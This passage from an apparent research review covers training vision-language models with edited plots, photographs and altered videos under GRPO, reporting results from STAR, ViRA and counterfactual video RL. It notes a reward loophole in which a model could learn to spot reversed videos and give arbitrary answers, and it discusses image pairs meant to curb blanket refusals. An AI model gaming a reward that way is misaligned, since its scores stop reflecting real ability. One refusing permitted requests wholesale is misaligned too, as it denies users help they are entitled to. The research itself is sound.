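Training on a mixture that was one-third plots gave more than 80% of the full gain and kept performance on ordinary questions at about the untrained level. But training on ordinary questions alone scored 2.9 points higher on ViRL39K than training on the mixture. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may not recur.

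Training only on plots mainly hurt performance on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The plot questions had no answer options, so the model may have lost the habit of picking one rather than the ability to understand the pictures.

### Photographs

Photographs are harder to control than plots, but models make the same kind of mistake with them. *STAR* (2026) edited the detail that determined the answer in 6,176 images. Even when models had answered correctly about both the original image and the relevant details shown alone, they gave the old answer for 10.6% to 12.2% of the edited images.

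Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, used edited photographs for training. In one test photo, a woman in a street holds up a smartphone, and two edited versions replace it with a calculator and a TV remote. Without a tool for zooming in, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna answered "smartphone" for all three. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B a zoom tool and trained it with a reward for correct final answers. They counted a set as solved only if the model got all three versions right:

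| Maximum size of each view | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | With a bonus for whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 megapixels | 21.1% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| 1 megapixel | 26.2% | 50.2% | 46.9% |
| 2 megapixels | 31.4% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 megapixels | 34.4% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| 16.8 megapixels | 34.6% | 59.3% | 63.3% |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement, which supports leaving the reward alone. The researchers also made 78 sets without editing, by swapping real objects between shots, and on these ordinary GRPO did better than the bonus method at four of the five sizes. But more than half of the training items were single images, so these results don't show how much the edited sets contributed.

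The bonus multiplies each advantage by $1 + 0.5w$, where $w$ is the product of the model's accuracies on the other versions. If those accuracies are 80% and 50%, $w$ is 0.4 and the advantage grows by 20%. Training with the bonus raised the share of edited sets solved by 4.6 to 7.4 percentage points over the same method without it.

How GRPO groups responses also matters. When it compares responses to each version separately, a model that always answers "smartphone" gets an advantage of zero, because all its responses to a given version earn the same reward. If GRPO instead pools the three versions, each "smartphone" response to the original photo gets an advantage of +1.41. At the largest size, pooling lowered the share of solved sets from 59.3% to 52.6%.

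Making such images takes a lot of work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, kept only about 700 of 2,000 edited photographs after checking for visible flaws and unintended changes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also reports many rejected images and suggests that image generators tend to favour familiar features. That is a problem when an edit is meant to contradict what a model expects.

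Xu and colleagues found that adding 7,000 pairs to GRPO training with an ordinary reward raised the average on 12 benchmarks by only 0.4 points for one model and 0.2 for another. Using the same pairs in a separate training loss raised it by 2.0 and 1.6 points. But in their task the model had to choose which of two images supported a given answer, so a guess was right half the time. The result shows that the task built from the pairs matters, but it doesn't contradict the results from plots.

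### Changing the reward or objective as well

Developers can train a model on altered videos without writing new answers by rewarding it for changing its answer only when the alteration should change it. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, flipped videos horizontally or played them backwards. If a question asks which way a car moves, flipping the video should change the answer, so any answer except the original one earns the reward. If the question asks for the car's colour, the original answer still earns it.

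On a test of paired videos, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.4% before training, 48.2% after ordinary GRPO and 54.8% with this method. Giving ordinary GRPO twice as many responses per question raised its score only to 50.2%. Using the altered videos only to adjust the rewards for the original ones gave a score of 48.8%.

GRPO's scaling can explain why such adjustments do little. If every correct response to the original video gets the same bonus $C$, its advantage, ignoring the format reward, is

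$$\frac{(1+C)(r_i - \bar r)}{(1+C)\,s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The bonus cancels out. Training on the altered video as a separate example avoids this.

The new reward has a loophole, because a model can earn it with a wrong answer about a reversed video, as long as that answer differs from the one about the original. A model might learn to detect reversed videos and give arbitrary answers about them. The test results suggest this didn't happen on a large scale, since the model had to answer correctly about both versions. It also improved on videos with reordered segments, which it had not been trained on.

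Gao and colleagues, whose tests without images appeared earlier, change the training objective instead of the questions. Their method encourages the model to change its response when random parts of the image are masked, and to respond similarly when slight noise is added. A 7B model trained this way averaged 65.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 62.0% with GRPO. *CFPO* (2026) similarly penalises a model for responding the same way when the visual evidence changes. These methods need no new questions or answers, but they reward a changed response even if the change has nothing to do with reading the image correctly.

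### Open-ended and safety questions

Yao and colleagues' safety questions don't have exact answers like those for the plots, which a program can check almost without error. Suppose a user asks "How do I use this?" about two photos, one of a fire extinguisher and one of a hand grenade. The model should answer for the extinguisher and refuse for the grenade, so it can't get both right without using the picture. Pairs like this could therefore discourage blanket refusals.

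They would not stop the outcome-only reward (R1) from favouring vague answers. The answer-aware reward (R2) would do better if the two reference answers shared few words.

Some safety questions also have no useful pair. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour, the model should refuse whatever the photo shows. Developers could find such questions by sampling responses with and without the image, as with the plots, and make pairs only for questions where the image changes the right response.
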